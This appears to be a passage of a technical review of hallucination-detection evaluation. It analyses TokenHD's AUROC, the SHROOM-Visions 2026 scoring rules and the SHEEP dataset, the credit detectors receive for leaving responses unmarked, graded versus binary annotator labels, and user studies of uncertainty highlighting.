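| AUROC, TokenHD | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| AUROC, o4-mini | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| AUPRC, TokenHD | 0.754 | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| AUPRC, o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.642 | 0.591 | 0.609 |

TokenHD leads everywhere on these measures, although o4-mini has the higher F1 on flawed solutions in all four benchmarks. Part of the lead comes from the way the comparison works, because binary marks give most tokens the same score and each tie counts only half. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that AUROC then equals the average of the fraction of hallucinated tokens that are marked and the fraction of clean tokens that are left unmarked.

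Suppose a detector gives 60% of hallucinated tokens a high score, 30% a middle score and 10% a low score. For clean tokens, the figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. Its AUROC is 0.89. If it instead only marks each token as hallucinated or clean, its AUROC falls to 0.85 when it marks the high- and middle-scoring tokens as hallucinated, and to 0.78 when it marks only the high-scoring ones. The first loss is about as large as o4-mini's deficit on Math-500, even though the detector's underlying scores are unchanged.

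Min and colleagues argue that the difference in output reflects a real difference in capability. That is reasonable for a single call to a critic, which returns a list of fragments. But their own pipeline gets graded scores from critics by averaging repeated checks, and using those averages would have made the comparison fairer. Alternatively, Muschelli suggests comparing the binary predictor with the graded one at its best cut-off. The F1 comparison comes close to this, and o4-mini scores higher on it.

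### Binary references made by models

The test references average the judgements of GPT-5 and o3, and a token counts as hallucinated only if the average exceeds 0.5. If GPT-5 always marks a token and o3 never does, the token counts as clean. The main test is therefore binary, even though the training labels are graded, so it can't show whether a score of 0.3 means anything different from a score of 0.1.

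Human raters, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the existing reference marks but did not mark the errors independently. The average rating was 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. Known final answers provide some outside evidence, since a solution in the correct set must end with the right answer. But they don't show where a flawed solution goes wrong, so if the critics and the reference models mark the same correct step as an error, TokenHD's score rises when it repeats that mistake.

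Min and colleagues do not check calibration. They report no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram, and their tests of moving the cut-off by ±0.05 don't measure calibration. The model card for the smallest detector, Hugging Face's *Add TokenHD-0.6B model weights and card*, nevertheless describes the output as a "per-token hallucination probability" and mentions no recalibration. Even under the plain loss, the score would estimate the critics' weighted vote, which approximates how often GPT-5 and o3 would mark the token. That rate may differ from the probability that the token is wrong.

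### Correcting and choosing solutions

TokenHD's marks slightly helped GPT-4o-mini correct its own flawed Math-500 solutions. The model corrected 16.9% of them within three attempts when told only that its answer was wrong. Marked paragraphs raised this to 19.1%, TokenHD's marked tokens to 19.9%, and the reference marks to 20.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 236 solutions, in which case the model corrected two more solutions with marked tokens than with marked paragraphs.

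The graded scores were more useful for choosing among ten new solutions to each problem. At least one of the ten was correct for 56.4% of the problems, which is the most any method of choosing could get right. Taking the most common answer was right for 25.8% of the problems, choosing the solution with the lowest average token score for 31.8%, and choosing the solution with the single lowest-scoring token for 35.2%. The last result is surprising, because even a badly flawed solution contains harmless tokens. Each token's score probably carries some information about the whole solution. Binary marks would not work for this method, because almost every solution has at least one unmarked token and would tie at 0.

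## SHROOM-Visions 2026: what the scores reward

SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 competition in the series that includes Mu-SHROOM, tested span detectors on text about images. Given an image, a prompt such as a question about it, and a response, a detector had to give each character in the response a probability of being hallucinated and assign each hallucinated span one of five error types. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) report 27 teams and 623 submissions in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. They present the scoring as a continuation of the 2025 rules, but they changed what counts as a hallucinated character, and this change affects which detectors score well.

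### The SHEEP dataset

The task used SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 responses divided evenly between Chinese, English, French and Italian. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) wanted a benchmark that would remain useful after current models were replaced. A detector tested only on the output of a few models may have learned patterns specific to those models, which newer ones soon replace. The dataset therefore combines 18,400 responses from five vision-language models with 1,600 written by people.

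The images and questions come from two existing collections. HaloQuest has visually difficult images and questions with false premises, and VISaGE has images of objects with unusual properties, such as a three-legged cat. Half of the model responses are a random sample. For the other half, the organizers used a language model to predict which errors each response contained, then selected responses to include more of the rarer types. People also wrote 100 responses in each language, each with one type of deliberate error. The organizers machine-translated these into the other three languages and corrected the translations. All the human-written responses are in the test set, so participants could not train on them.

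Three annotators marked almost every response. The error types are invention (something that isn't in the image), mischaracterization (something visible but wrongly described), misread text, miscounting, and other. Annotators had to mark factual claims that the image couldn't verify, but not expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". They agreed most on the human-written responses and least on the random sample.

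### One annotator is now enough

In 2025, a character belonged to the IoU reference if more than half of the annotators marked it. In 2026, it belongs if any annotator marked it, even if only one in three did.

Suppose one annotator marks a phrase and the other two mark nothing. Under the 2025 rule, a system gets an IoU of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks the phrase. The 2026 rule reverses these scores.

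A French training example from Mickus and colleagues is less extreme. The response said that a black sheep was grazing with its head down. One annotator marked four phrases, the second marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the whole response. Of the 168 characters in the response, 127 were marked by at least two annotators.

| What a detector marks | Characters | IoU, 2025 rule | IoU, 2026 rule |
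|---|---|---|---|
| The first annotator's four phrases | 90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Everything that at least two annotators marked | 127 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The whole response | 168 | 0.76 | 1 |

Under the new rule, the best strategy here is to copy the least selective annotator.

If each annotator independently has a probability *q* of marking a character, the chance that at least one of three marks it is 1 − (1 − *q*)³, which passes one half when *q* is about 0.21. Under the majority rule, the chance that at least two mark it passes one half at *q* = 0.5. The new reference also grows with the number of annotators. If 5% of readers would mark a word, a panel of three puts it in the reference 14% of the time, and a panel of twelve, like some of the English panels in 2025, would do so 46% of the time.

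This matters a lot on SHEEP, where 80–86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one annotator, according to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*. If we pool the characters of all responses, a detector that marked exactly the text that a majority of annotators marked would have an IoU of 0.14 to 0.20 under the new rule. The new rule counts any real errors that two annotators overlooked, but it also counts every careless or overlong mark.

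The Vroom-Vroom team adapted to this by having five vision-language models mark each response and keeping the characters that at least two models marked. On average, only 0.74 annotators had marked each character with exactly two model votes, so many of these characters would have failed a majority test. When the team required three votes, its average IoU over the four test languages fell from 0.494 to 0.457, and its average correlation from 0.573 to 0.537.

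The same cut-off applies to the detector's scores, so any score above 0 counts as a mark. A score of 0.1 on a doubtful word didn't affect IoU in 2025, but it now affects IoU as much as a 0.9 does. A team that submits the raw output of a token classifier therefore marks the whole response, unless it first sets low scores to 0.

### The two correlations

Vázquez and colleagues define the main correlation as Spearman's, calculated within each response and averaged over responses. Abebe and Moslem (2026) describe it as Pearson correlation in *SpanCalib-VLM*. But the English test result they report, 0.3212, matches the official score for their entry, so both papers are describing the same number, and the organisers' definition is more reliable. Their validation result of 0.413 comes from their own evaluation and may be a Pearson correlation. If so, part of the apparent fall between validation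 and test comes from a change of measure.

Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions*, the task's web page, calls this metric "Confidence Calibration". Like its 2025 predecessor, the metric tests only the order of the scores within a response, not their calibration.

A second correlation takes the error type into account. For each type that appears in the reference or the prediction, the organisers calculate the correlation using only the marks of that type, then average over the types. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko, 2026) gives the example "There are five apples and a banana", about an image that shows exactly three apples. "Five" is a miscount and "a banana" is an invention. Suppose all annotators agree on this, and a detector marks exactly these two phrases but labels both as inventions. Its IoU and plain correlation are both 1. However, it has no marks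 for miscounting, which scores 0, and the four characters of "five" are wrongly marked as invention, which lowers the correlation for that type to 0.75. The average is 0.38.

Kulakov and colleagues trained a classifier to choose each span's error type. Compared with giving every span the most common type, this raised their average correlation with error types from 0.248 to 0.336, while the plain correlation rose by only 0.004. Another English entry, from NSU TEAM, had a respectable plain correlation of 0.46 but only 0.22 with error types, so its main weakness was classifying the errors.

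### The best scores and the ranking

The table gives the highest score in each language, with the score for marking nothing at all.

| Language | Correlation | Correlation with error type | IoU | Marking nothing, all three metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

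Vázquez and colleagues report that the best systems averaged 0.58 for correlation, 0.46 for correlation with error type, and 0.51 for IoU. TÜRKSAT, which combined the judgements of several models and trained token classifiers on them, led in English. Vroom-Vroom led in the other languages, except on Italian IoU, where TÜRKSAT was slightly ahead. These IoU scores aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the data and the cut-off both changed.

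The leading detectors did well on the human-written errors. In English, Vroom-Vroom had a correlation of 0.68 on the human-written responses and 0.44 on the random sample. A response with one deliberate error is probably easier to mark, and annotators agreed more about these responses, so the difference doesn't prove that detectors generalise better to human writing than to model output.

The organisers tested how stable the ranking was by recalculating it on 25,000 random resamples of the test responses. TÜRKSAT ranked first in English by correlation with error type, but its 95% interval ran from 1st to 10th place. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that small differences between entries don't show that one system is better than another.

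That conclusion is sound, but the intervals look much too wide. A system that marks nothing scores 1 on every clean response and 0 on the rest. In English, it averages 0.155 over 1,201 responses, so the standard error is √(0.155 × 0.845 / 1,201), or about 0.010, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.18. The published intervals for this system are 0.07 to 0.25 for IoU and 0.03 to 0.30 for the correlations. Resamples of only a few dozen responses would produce intervals this wide.

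If the resamples were as large as the test set, TÜRKSAT would probably never fall to tenth place, because it leads the tenth entry by 0.11. Its lead over Vroom-Vroom is only 0.008, which is still too small to determine which system ranks first.

### Credit for marking nothing

The organisers' constant baseline marks nothing and scores 0.1549 on all three English metrics, which is the share of clean responses in the English test set (186 of 1,201). Its scores in the other languages also equal the share of clean responses. Vázquez and colleagues write that items with empty predictions or references get 1.0, but the baseline's score shows that both have to be empty. In 2025, a response could count as clean for IoU but not for correlation. Now a response is clean only if no annotator marked anything, so the metrics agree on which responses are clean. One entry, WINNAR749, matches the baseline's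 scores in every language and on every part of the test set, so its fine-tuned model almost certainly marked nothing.

Other detectors also left many responses unmarked. Clean responses, in which no annotator marked anything, make up 15.5–25.5% of the test set, depending on the language, but on average the submitted systems marked nothing in 30.7–46.0% of responses. In English, the figures are 15.5% and 31.8%, so even if the systems left every clean response unmarked, more than half of the responses they left unmarked would be ones in which an annotator had marked something.

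The credit varies greatly between parts of the test set. In Chinese, marking nothing gets 0.48 on the random sample and 0.05 on the human-written responses. (It scores above 0 on the latter because all three annotators sometimes left a deliberate error unmarked.) Abebe and Moslem's Chinese entry had an IoU of 0.54 on the random sample and 0.16 on the human-written responses. In English, L1cache, a detector that doesn't use the image, had almost the same correlation as Vroom-Vroom on the random sample (0.436 against 0.440) but a much lower one on the human-written responses (0.297 against 0.684).

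This may partly explain another of the organisers' findings. Detector rankings were similar on the human-written and preselected responses, but the rankings on the random sample agreed less with either. When detectors were ranked by correlation with error type in Chinese, the rank correlation between the random and human-written parts was only 0.575. When nearly half of the responses are clean, a ranking depends heavily on how readily each detector leaves a response unmarked.

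Vázquez and colleagues also found that entries with a high IoU tended to have high correlations. Some of this relationship follows from the scoring rules, because any response that a detector leaves unmarked gets the same score on all three metrics.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Abebe and Moslem report separate IoU scores for clean and hallucinated responses, which makes it possible to see where an overall score comes from. SpanCalib-VLM, their detector, had an IoU of 0.391 on 379 English validation responses. It scored 0.913 on the clean ones and 0.196 on the hallucinated ones. If π is the share of clean responses, then

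0.391 = π × 0.913 + (1 − π) × 0.196,

so π is about 0.27. Clean responses contributed 0.25 to the overall score and hallucinated ones contributed 0.14. Nearly two thirds of the IoU came from responses with nothing to find.

The table shows the detector at three cut-offs. The last column shows the calculated overall IoU if 15.5% of the responses were clean, as in the English test set, and the detector did equally well on each kind of response.

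| Cut-off | IoU, hallucinated | IoU, clean | Overall, validation | Overall, 15.5% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.217 | 0.854 | 0.390 | 0.316 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.913 | 0.391 | 0.307 |
| 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.990 | 0.317 | 0.208 |
| Marking nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.155 |

At a cut-off of 0.50, the detector's IoU on hallucinated responses falls by two thirds, but its overall validation score falls by only a fifth.

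SpanCalib-VLM's IoU was 0.255 on the real test set, down from 0.391. Abebe and Moslem attribute the fall to the difficulty of applying tuned span boundaries to new data. But the smaller share of clean responses would by itself have reduced the score to 0.307, about 60% of the fall.

In the same paper, the language model Qwen3.5-4B, without any training on the task, had an overall IoU of 0.268 in French and 0.226 in English. The French score is higher only because the model marked almost nothing in French, which is the right answer for clean responses. On hallucinated responses, its IoU was 0.020 in French and 0.173 in English.

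An overall score can also hide an improvement on hallucinated responses. Kulakov and colleagues put each response into the prompt twice, so that their model had the whole text in context when it processed the second copy. On 157 English responses not used for any tuning, this raised IoU from 0.235 to 0.294 on the hallucinated responses, but only from 0.376 to 0.385 overall. Judging from these scores, the model left about 30 of the 33 clean responses unmarked with one copy and about 24 with two. The extra false alarms cancelled out most of the gain in the overall score, although with so few clean responses, the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

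In another test, Kulakov and colleagues gave their detector the wrong image for each response. It marked almost every response, and its IoU fell from 0.381 to 0.211, practically the same as the 0.210 that a detector would get by marking nothing on the same responses.

### When it pays to stay silent

The scoring gives weak detectors a reason to mark too little. Suppose a response has a probability *c* of being clean, and a detector typically reaches an IoU of *h* on hallucinated responses. Its expected score is *c* if it marks nothing and (1 − *c*)*h* if it marks something. Marking is better only if

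*c* < *h* / (1 + *h*).

With *h* at 0.2, close to SpanCalib-VLM's level, the limit is 1/6. If a response is 80% likely to contain a hallucination, such a detector has an expected score of 0.20 if it marks nothing and 0.16 if it marks a span. With *h* at 0.5, the limit rises to 1/3.

Teams that chose their cut-offs by overall IoU would have followed this incentive unintentionally. The training data would have strengthened it, because about 25% of English training responses are clean, compared with 15.5% of test responses. This probably explains some of the excess empty predictions, though a detector may also leave a response unmarked simply because it missed the error.

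*Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*, Srinivas Harish's paper for the competition, raised the issue. Vázquez and colleagues list it as a discussion of how abstention rates affect the metrics. The official results put an upper limit on this credit, because clean responses can't contribute more to a score than their share of the test set. For IoU, the limit is 32% of TÜRKSAT's English score, 48% of Vroom-Vroom's Chinese score, and 61% of Abebe and Moslem's English score. "Half" is therefore too high for the leading English entries on this test, but possible for weaker ones.

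Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics don't explicitly assess whether a detector was right to leave a response unmarked. They suggest that future evaluations add a separate metric for this.

Removing clean responses from the test would be a poor solution, because a detector could then mark something in every response with no penalty for false alarms. Readers also benefit when a detector leaves accurate text alone. It would be enough to report the IoU on hallucinated responses, the fraction of clean responses left unmarked, and the share of clean responses in the test. Anyone could then calculate the overall score for a different mix of responses.

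### Confidences with the right frequencies

The credit for marking no spans affects all three metrics, but the correlation has another weakness as a test of calibration. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, tried to calibrate an English detector by matching how often it output each confidence value to how often the corresponding annotator share occurred in the training data. They started with two versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, a large one they only prompted and a small one they trained on the task. The table gives the percentage of spans at each value.

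| Source | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training annotations | 71.2 | 20.7 | 8.1 |
| Large model, prompted | 0.0 | 1.2 | 98.8 |
| Small model, trained | 93.9 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Combined, before the final adjustment | 53.6 | 40.3 | 6.1 |

The team kept the large model's spans and gave each a confidence of 0.67 if it overlapped sufficiently with one of the small model's spans, and 0.33 otherwise. The team then changed some confidences to bring their frequencies closer to those in the training annotations. The submitted system had a correlation of 0.364, compared with 0.554 for the leader.

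Athar and colleagues conclude that matching the overall frequencies did not make the confidence of any particular span accurate. They are right, because a system could match the frequencies perfectly by assigning the three values to its spans at random. The method also relies on doubtful spans being as common in the test data as in the training data, which is unlikely because a third of the English test responses are human-written.

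However, the correlation of 0.364 is weak evidence for this conclusion. The system marked only 1.4 spans per response on average. When a response has a single marked span, the Spearman correlation is the same whether the span's confidence is 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The score therefore mostly reflects which text the system marked. Athar and colleagues don't report the correlation before the adjustment, so the adjustment's effect is also unknown.

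A better test would check whether spans scored 0.67 have an average annotator share of about 0.67. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* comes closer to this by reporting the average distance between predicted probabilities and annotator shares on labelled data held out from training. For its committee of models, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.34, depending on the error type. With three annotators, that is an error of about one vote.

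## Graded against binary training labels: controlled comparisons

Testing whether graded labels make a better detector requires training the same detector twice, once on the share of annotators who marked the text as hallucinated and once on the same annotations reduced to yes or no. Min and colleagues did not run this test for TokenHD. For span-level hallucination detection, the closest published experiment appears to be a single test of SpanCalib-VLM. Studies of images and sentences are better controlled, but they don't involve hallucinations.

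### SpanCalib-VLM's binary and graded heads

Abebe and Moslem built SpanCalib-VLM from two models. The first is a tagger that encodes the prompt and response with XLM-RoBERTa, adds image features, and passes each token to three small networks, called heads. The binary head is trained on yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy. The graded head is trained on annotator shares, using the squared difference between its score and the share as the loss. The third head predicts the error type. The total loss is the sum of the three heads' losses, weighted 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Since the heads share all the layers below them, the graded labels also influence the features that the binary head receives.

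The second model is Qwen3.5-4B, which Abebe and Moslem trained to list hallucinated spans. Its output is binary: a character is either in a listed span or not. The final score combines the two models:

score = 0.55 × tagger's score + 0.45 × (1 if Qwen marked the character, otherwise 0).

A phrase that the tagger scores at 0.3 gets 0.615 if Qwen marked it and 0.165 if Qwen did not. Text that Qwen marked always gets at least 0.45, and other text gets at most 0.55, so Qwen's marks largely determine which text ranks highest, and the tagger's scores mainly order the characters within each group.

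### Removing the graded loss

Abebe and Moslem then set the weight of the graded loss to 0. The table gives the results on 379 English validation responses, along with those of the two models on their own.

| Version | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.413 | 0.391 |
| Without the graded loss | 0.318 | 0.330 |
| Without the image encoder | 0.413 | 0.388 |
| Tagger alone | 0.369 | 0.326 |
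| Qwen alone | 0.285 | 0.375 |

Removing the graded loss lowered the correlation by 0.095, more than any other change tested, and the paper concludes that training directly on the shares is essential. Removing the image encoder made almost no difference, so the tagger has probably learned which kinds of phrases annotators tend to mark rather than whether a phrase fits the picture.

The conclusion is too strong, partly because the experiment set the graded head's weight to 0, so that it learned nothing, instead of training it on binary labels. Abebe and Moslem don't say which head supplied the tagger's scores in that version. If the graded head did, its scores were practically random, and the test measured the harm of adding noise to Qwen's marks. The correlation of 0.318 is above Qwen's own 0.285, which suggests that the scores were informative and came from the binary head. In that case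 the test is closer to a comparison of labels, but the loss function also changed, from squared error to cross-entropy. A cleaner test would keep the graded head and its squared error, and round its training labels to 0 or 1.

The drop in IoU is even harder to attribute to the labels. Without the graded loss, the combined system had a lower IoU than Qwen alone. Retuning the combination weights could have prevented this, because a weight of 0 on the tagger reproduces Qwen's marks, which have an IoU of 0.375. Compared with a retuned system, the graded loss would add at most 0.016 to IoU, rather than 0.061.

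The printed formula also doesn't fully explain the results. At the cut-offs Abebe and Moslem recommend, which are all below 0.45, every character that Qwen marks counts as hallucinated. The combined system therefore can't leave more clean responses unmarked than Qwen does alone, yet the reported figures are 91.3% for the combined system and 88.5% for Qwen. Either the program includes a step that the formula leaves out, or the two rows use different output from Qwen.

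The difference in correlation, 0.095, is probably too large to be chance. It is more than twice the variation of about 0.04 that occurs without any change of label. The tagger's validation correlation ranged from 0.330 to 0.369 over five epochs (passes through the training data), and the paper gives both 0.369 and 0.406 for the tagger alone on English. But Abebe and Moslem chose the full system's epoch, weights and cut-off on these same 379 responses, and they report no test score for the version without the graded loss.

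Gains measured on a tuning split can shrink considerably on held-out data. Repeating the response in the prompt raised Kulakov and colleagues' overall IoU by 0.029 on the responses they had used for tuning, but by only 0.009 on held-out responses. Repeated runs of a simpler version of their detector varied by about 0.006, so the smaller gain is barely distinguishable from noise.

### Other entries in SHROOM-Visions

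Several other teams in the competition trained on graded labels. Vázquez and colleagues report that CPS Lab trained a linear probe on them and that TÜRKSAT trained token classifiers to reproduce the graded judgements of larger models. Bit-by-bit added heads that output probabilities, and dynamos built graded spans from a token classifier's scores. None of these descriptions includes a comparison with binary labels.

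Kulakov and colleagues used both kinds of label in one detector. They trained its score for each character on the share of annotators who marked that character, and used binary labels to train a separate output that predicts where each span begins and continues. The detector takes its spans from this second output. This division suits a competition that evaluates spans and graded scores separately. Their experiments varied the adapters, the image and the number of copies of the response, but not the labels, so the contribution of each kind of label is unknown.

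*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* trained models to write one of three probabilities, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, beside each span. Gemma-4's average distance from the annotator shares was 0.33 to 0.38 after training, depending on the error type, compared with 0.39 to 0.50 when the team only prompted it with six examples. Those examples included the same three probabilities, so the comparison shows the benefit of training, not of graded labels.

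A detector can also do fairly well without training on graded labels. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary cross-entropy to classify each token as one of the five error types or "none". A token's score is 1 minus the probability of "none". On the test set, its scores had an average correlation of 0.454 with annotator shares over the four languages, compared with 0.467 for Kulakov and colleagues' detector, which used a graded loss, and 0.360 for SpanCalib-VLM. The three detectors differ in almost everything, so these figures can't show that the type of label is unimportant.

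### What a binary label loses

One reason binary labels work as well as they do is that they can preserve the ranking of words. Suppose a fraction *q* of readers would mark a certain kind of word, and three independently chosen readers annotate each example. A detector trained on the share of annotators who mark each word learns *q*. One trained on majority labels learns the chance that at least two annotators mark the word, 3*q*² − 2*q*³. If one annotator is enough for a positive label, it learns 1 − (1 − *q*)³. All three quantities rise with *q*, so with unlimited data the three detectors would rank words in the same order and have the same Spearman correlation.

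They need different amounts of data. The table shows how many binary examples give as precise an estimate of *q* as 100 examples with shares, based on the standard large-sample formula.

| Readers who would mark the word | Majority labels needed | "At least one annotator" labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 311 | 112 |
| 30% | 152 | 149 |
| 60% | 138 | 325 |

For words that few readers would mark, majority labels lose about two thirds of the information, because two of the three annotators seldom mark the same such word. Labels that require only one annotator to mark a word lose very little. Only one annotator marked most of the marked text in SHEEP, so the advantage of graded labels there should depend heavily on which binary labels they replace. The exact numbers would differ in practice because real annotators aren't independent or interchangeable.

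The calculation concerns only the order of the scores. Making a score equal the share would also require converting the binary detector's output, for example with Platt scaling fitted to shares.

### Images and sentences

Two studies outside hallucination detection make the comparison directly. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers either on the full distribution of annotators' votes or on the majority label alone. They used sentence pairs from ChaosNLI (100 annotators per item), politeness judgements from POPQUORN (an average of 6.7 per item) and photographs from CIFAR-10H (about 50 per item). They selected the photographs to include many that people disagree about. For each dataset, they trained only a small network on top of a fixed pretrained model and repeated this with ten random seeds.

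The table gives accuracy against the majority label and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the annotators' distribution, which is 0 when the model reproduces the votes exactly.

| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, graded labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
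| CIFAR-10H, selected | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Graded labels improved accuracy on ChaosNLI but did not significantly change it on the other two datasets. In Singh and colleagues' results, divergence fell by 13%, 16% and 32%. These reductions average 20%, but the paper reports an average of 32%.

Lower divergence is also expected, because training on graded labels minimises the same quantity, apart from a constant. A model trained on majority labels learns to be more confident than the annotators were as a group, and fitting temperature scaling to the annotators' votes might remove part of the difference. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but they did find that the graded models' uncertainty followed the annotators' disagreement more closely from item to item. On ChaosNLI, the correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284. This is better evidence that the models learned something about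 individual items from the graded labels, though the correlation is still low.

Singh and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of label, and on ChaosNLI the learning rates they chose differ by a factor of ten. Separate tuning makes the comparison fairer, but it means that the results compare each label together with its tuned settings, rather than the labels alone.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting wrong labels with new votes from the benefit of the extra information in the distribution of those votes. On a set of ambiguous images, replacing the original labels with the new majority label raised accuracy by 1% to 4%. Replacing the new majority label with the distribution added a further 4.0 to 7.1 points.

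Training on binary labels can still give better scores when the test is binary. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) counted an emotion as positive if any annotator had chosen it, the same rule SHROOM-Visions uses to build its IoU reference. Training on these labels gave the highest F1, while training on the share of annotators who chose each emotion gave a better fit to their votes. Span detectors might show the same pattern, with binary labels improving IoU and graded labels improving correlation.

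### One vote at a time

Training can also use annotators' disagreement without computing vote shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) trained an image classifier on a single vote per image in each epoch. One version draws the vote at random, and another cycles through all the votes for the image.

For a word that two of three annotators marked, the graded loss at a score *s* is

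−(2/3) log *s* − (1/3) log(1 − *s*).

With single votes, the loss is −log *s* in about two epochs out of three and −log(1 − *s*) in the rest. The average is the same, so the best score is still 2/3. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove this for any number of classes when the vote is drawn at random. However, individual training steps become noisier, and the added noise is greatest where annotators disagree.

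They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, training from scratch for 200 epochs. The table gives the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and all the votes on unseen images (lower is better). For the first four rows, they drew the stated number of votes from each image's distribution.

| Votes per training image | Graded labels | Random vote each epoch | Cycling through votes |
|---|---|---|---|
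| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Full distribution | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

Single votes did better at every number of drawn votes. With the full distribution, the differences were not statistically significant.

The evidence for single votes is suggestive at best. The first four rows use five random seeds, and no individual difference remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh say the effect is strongest with 5 and 10 votes, but cycling through the votes gained 0.021 with 5 votes and 0.039 with 50. Graded labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25. More information shouldn't cause that, so chance differences between runs must be fairly large.

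The harm from discarding disagreement is much clearer. Training on the majority label gave a cross-entropy of 0.728, compared with 0.510 for the full vote distribution. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount, reached 0.626. Uniformly reducing certainty therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and the rest depends on information about which images people disagree on. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the vote distribution of another image, accuracy fell to 12%, near chance for ten classes.

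The two studies are compatible because they change different things. Singh and colleagues compared the distribution with the majority label and found that keeping the distribution was better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found this, but they mainly asked how to present the votes once a researcher has decided to keep them. An average of a few votes is a noisy estimate of what people in general think, and a network that receives the same inaccurate average in every epoch can eventually memorise it. Single votes are harder to memorise because they keep changing wherever annotators disagreed. With more votes, the average becomes more accurate and there is less error to memorise.

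### Three annotators per response

Most span datasets with graded labels have about three annotators, fewer than in any of these experiments. Applying the experiments' results to those datasets is an inference, since no one appears to have tested single votes on hallucinated spans.

Keeping annotators' disagreement in the labels is probably worthwhile, because it takes no extra work once the annotations exist, and the image and sentence studies found no significant loss of accuracy. But a share from three people is only a rough target. Training on single votes could help with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 by making them harder for the detector to memorise, but it can't help when all three people happen to agree about a phrase that divides readers in general.

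For spans, it would make sense to draw one annotator for the whole response in each epoch and use all of that person's marks. Every token would still have the right average label. Drawing a separate vote for each token could combine one person's start with another's end and produce a span that nobody marked. This requires each annotator's original marks, which Mu-SHROOM and SHROOM-Visions both provide.

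Training on single votes could help less when a model trains for only a few epochs. SpanCalib-VLM's tagger had its best validation correlation after two epochs, when it would have trained on labels from at most two of the three annotators for any response. Putting all three versions of a response into the same training step would solve this, but their average loss would then be the ordinary graded cross-entropy, and the protection against memorising would be lost. Single votes are therefore more promising for small detectors that train for many epochs than for large pretrained models that need only a few.

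## What readers do with graded highlights

Better labels can make a detector's scores more informative, but readers benefit only if seeing the scores helps them catch errors, and there is little evidence that it does. Two experiments come closest to comparing graded and binary highlights directly, but they collected people's opinions of each display and did not test whether people caught more errors. Other experiments compare highlights with no highlights, or with other ways of handling doubtful text.

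*U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people read long answers from language models, reports that participants found it difficult to judge directly whether a piece of information was uncertain. They looked instead for inconsistencies, densely packed details and conflicts with what they already knew. Those who knew too little about a topic to judge what was plausible tended to doubt the text in general.

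### Colouring everything or only doubtful text

In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues showed IBM employees an answer, a source text to check it against, and several displays of how well the source supported each part of the answer. Support scores ran from 0 (red) to 1 (green). One display coloured all the text by score, another coloured only text that scored below 0.5, and a third added the scores as numbers. Each display had a version that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms.

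Two experiments had 104 participants each. The first used an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, and the second used a medical answer and one about human resources. Participants rated their trust in the AI system and how easily they could determine the answer's accuracy, both from 1 to 7. In the second experiment they also ranked all seven displays, with 1 as the best. The table gives the averages for the versions that scored phrases.

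| Display | Trust, first | Trust, second | Ease, first | Ease, second | Rank, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| Colour on everything | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Colour only below 0.5 | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Numbers and coloured underlines | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |

In the second experiment, participants clearly preferred colour on every phrase. But neither experiment found a significant difference in trust or in ease of judging accuracy between colouring every phrase and colouring only the doubtful ones. Compared with plain text, colouring every phrase made accuracy significantly easier to judge in the first experiment but not in the second. Colouring every term made accuracy harder to judge in the second experiment, where the longer answer had 39 coloured terms.

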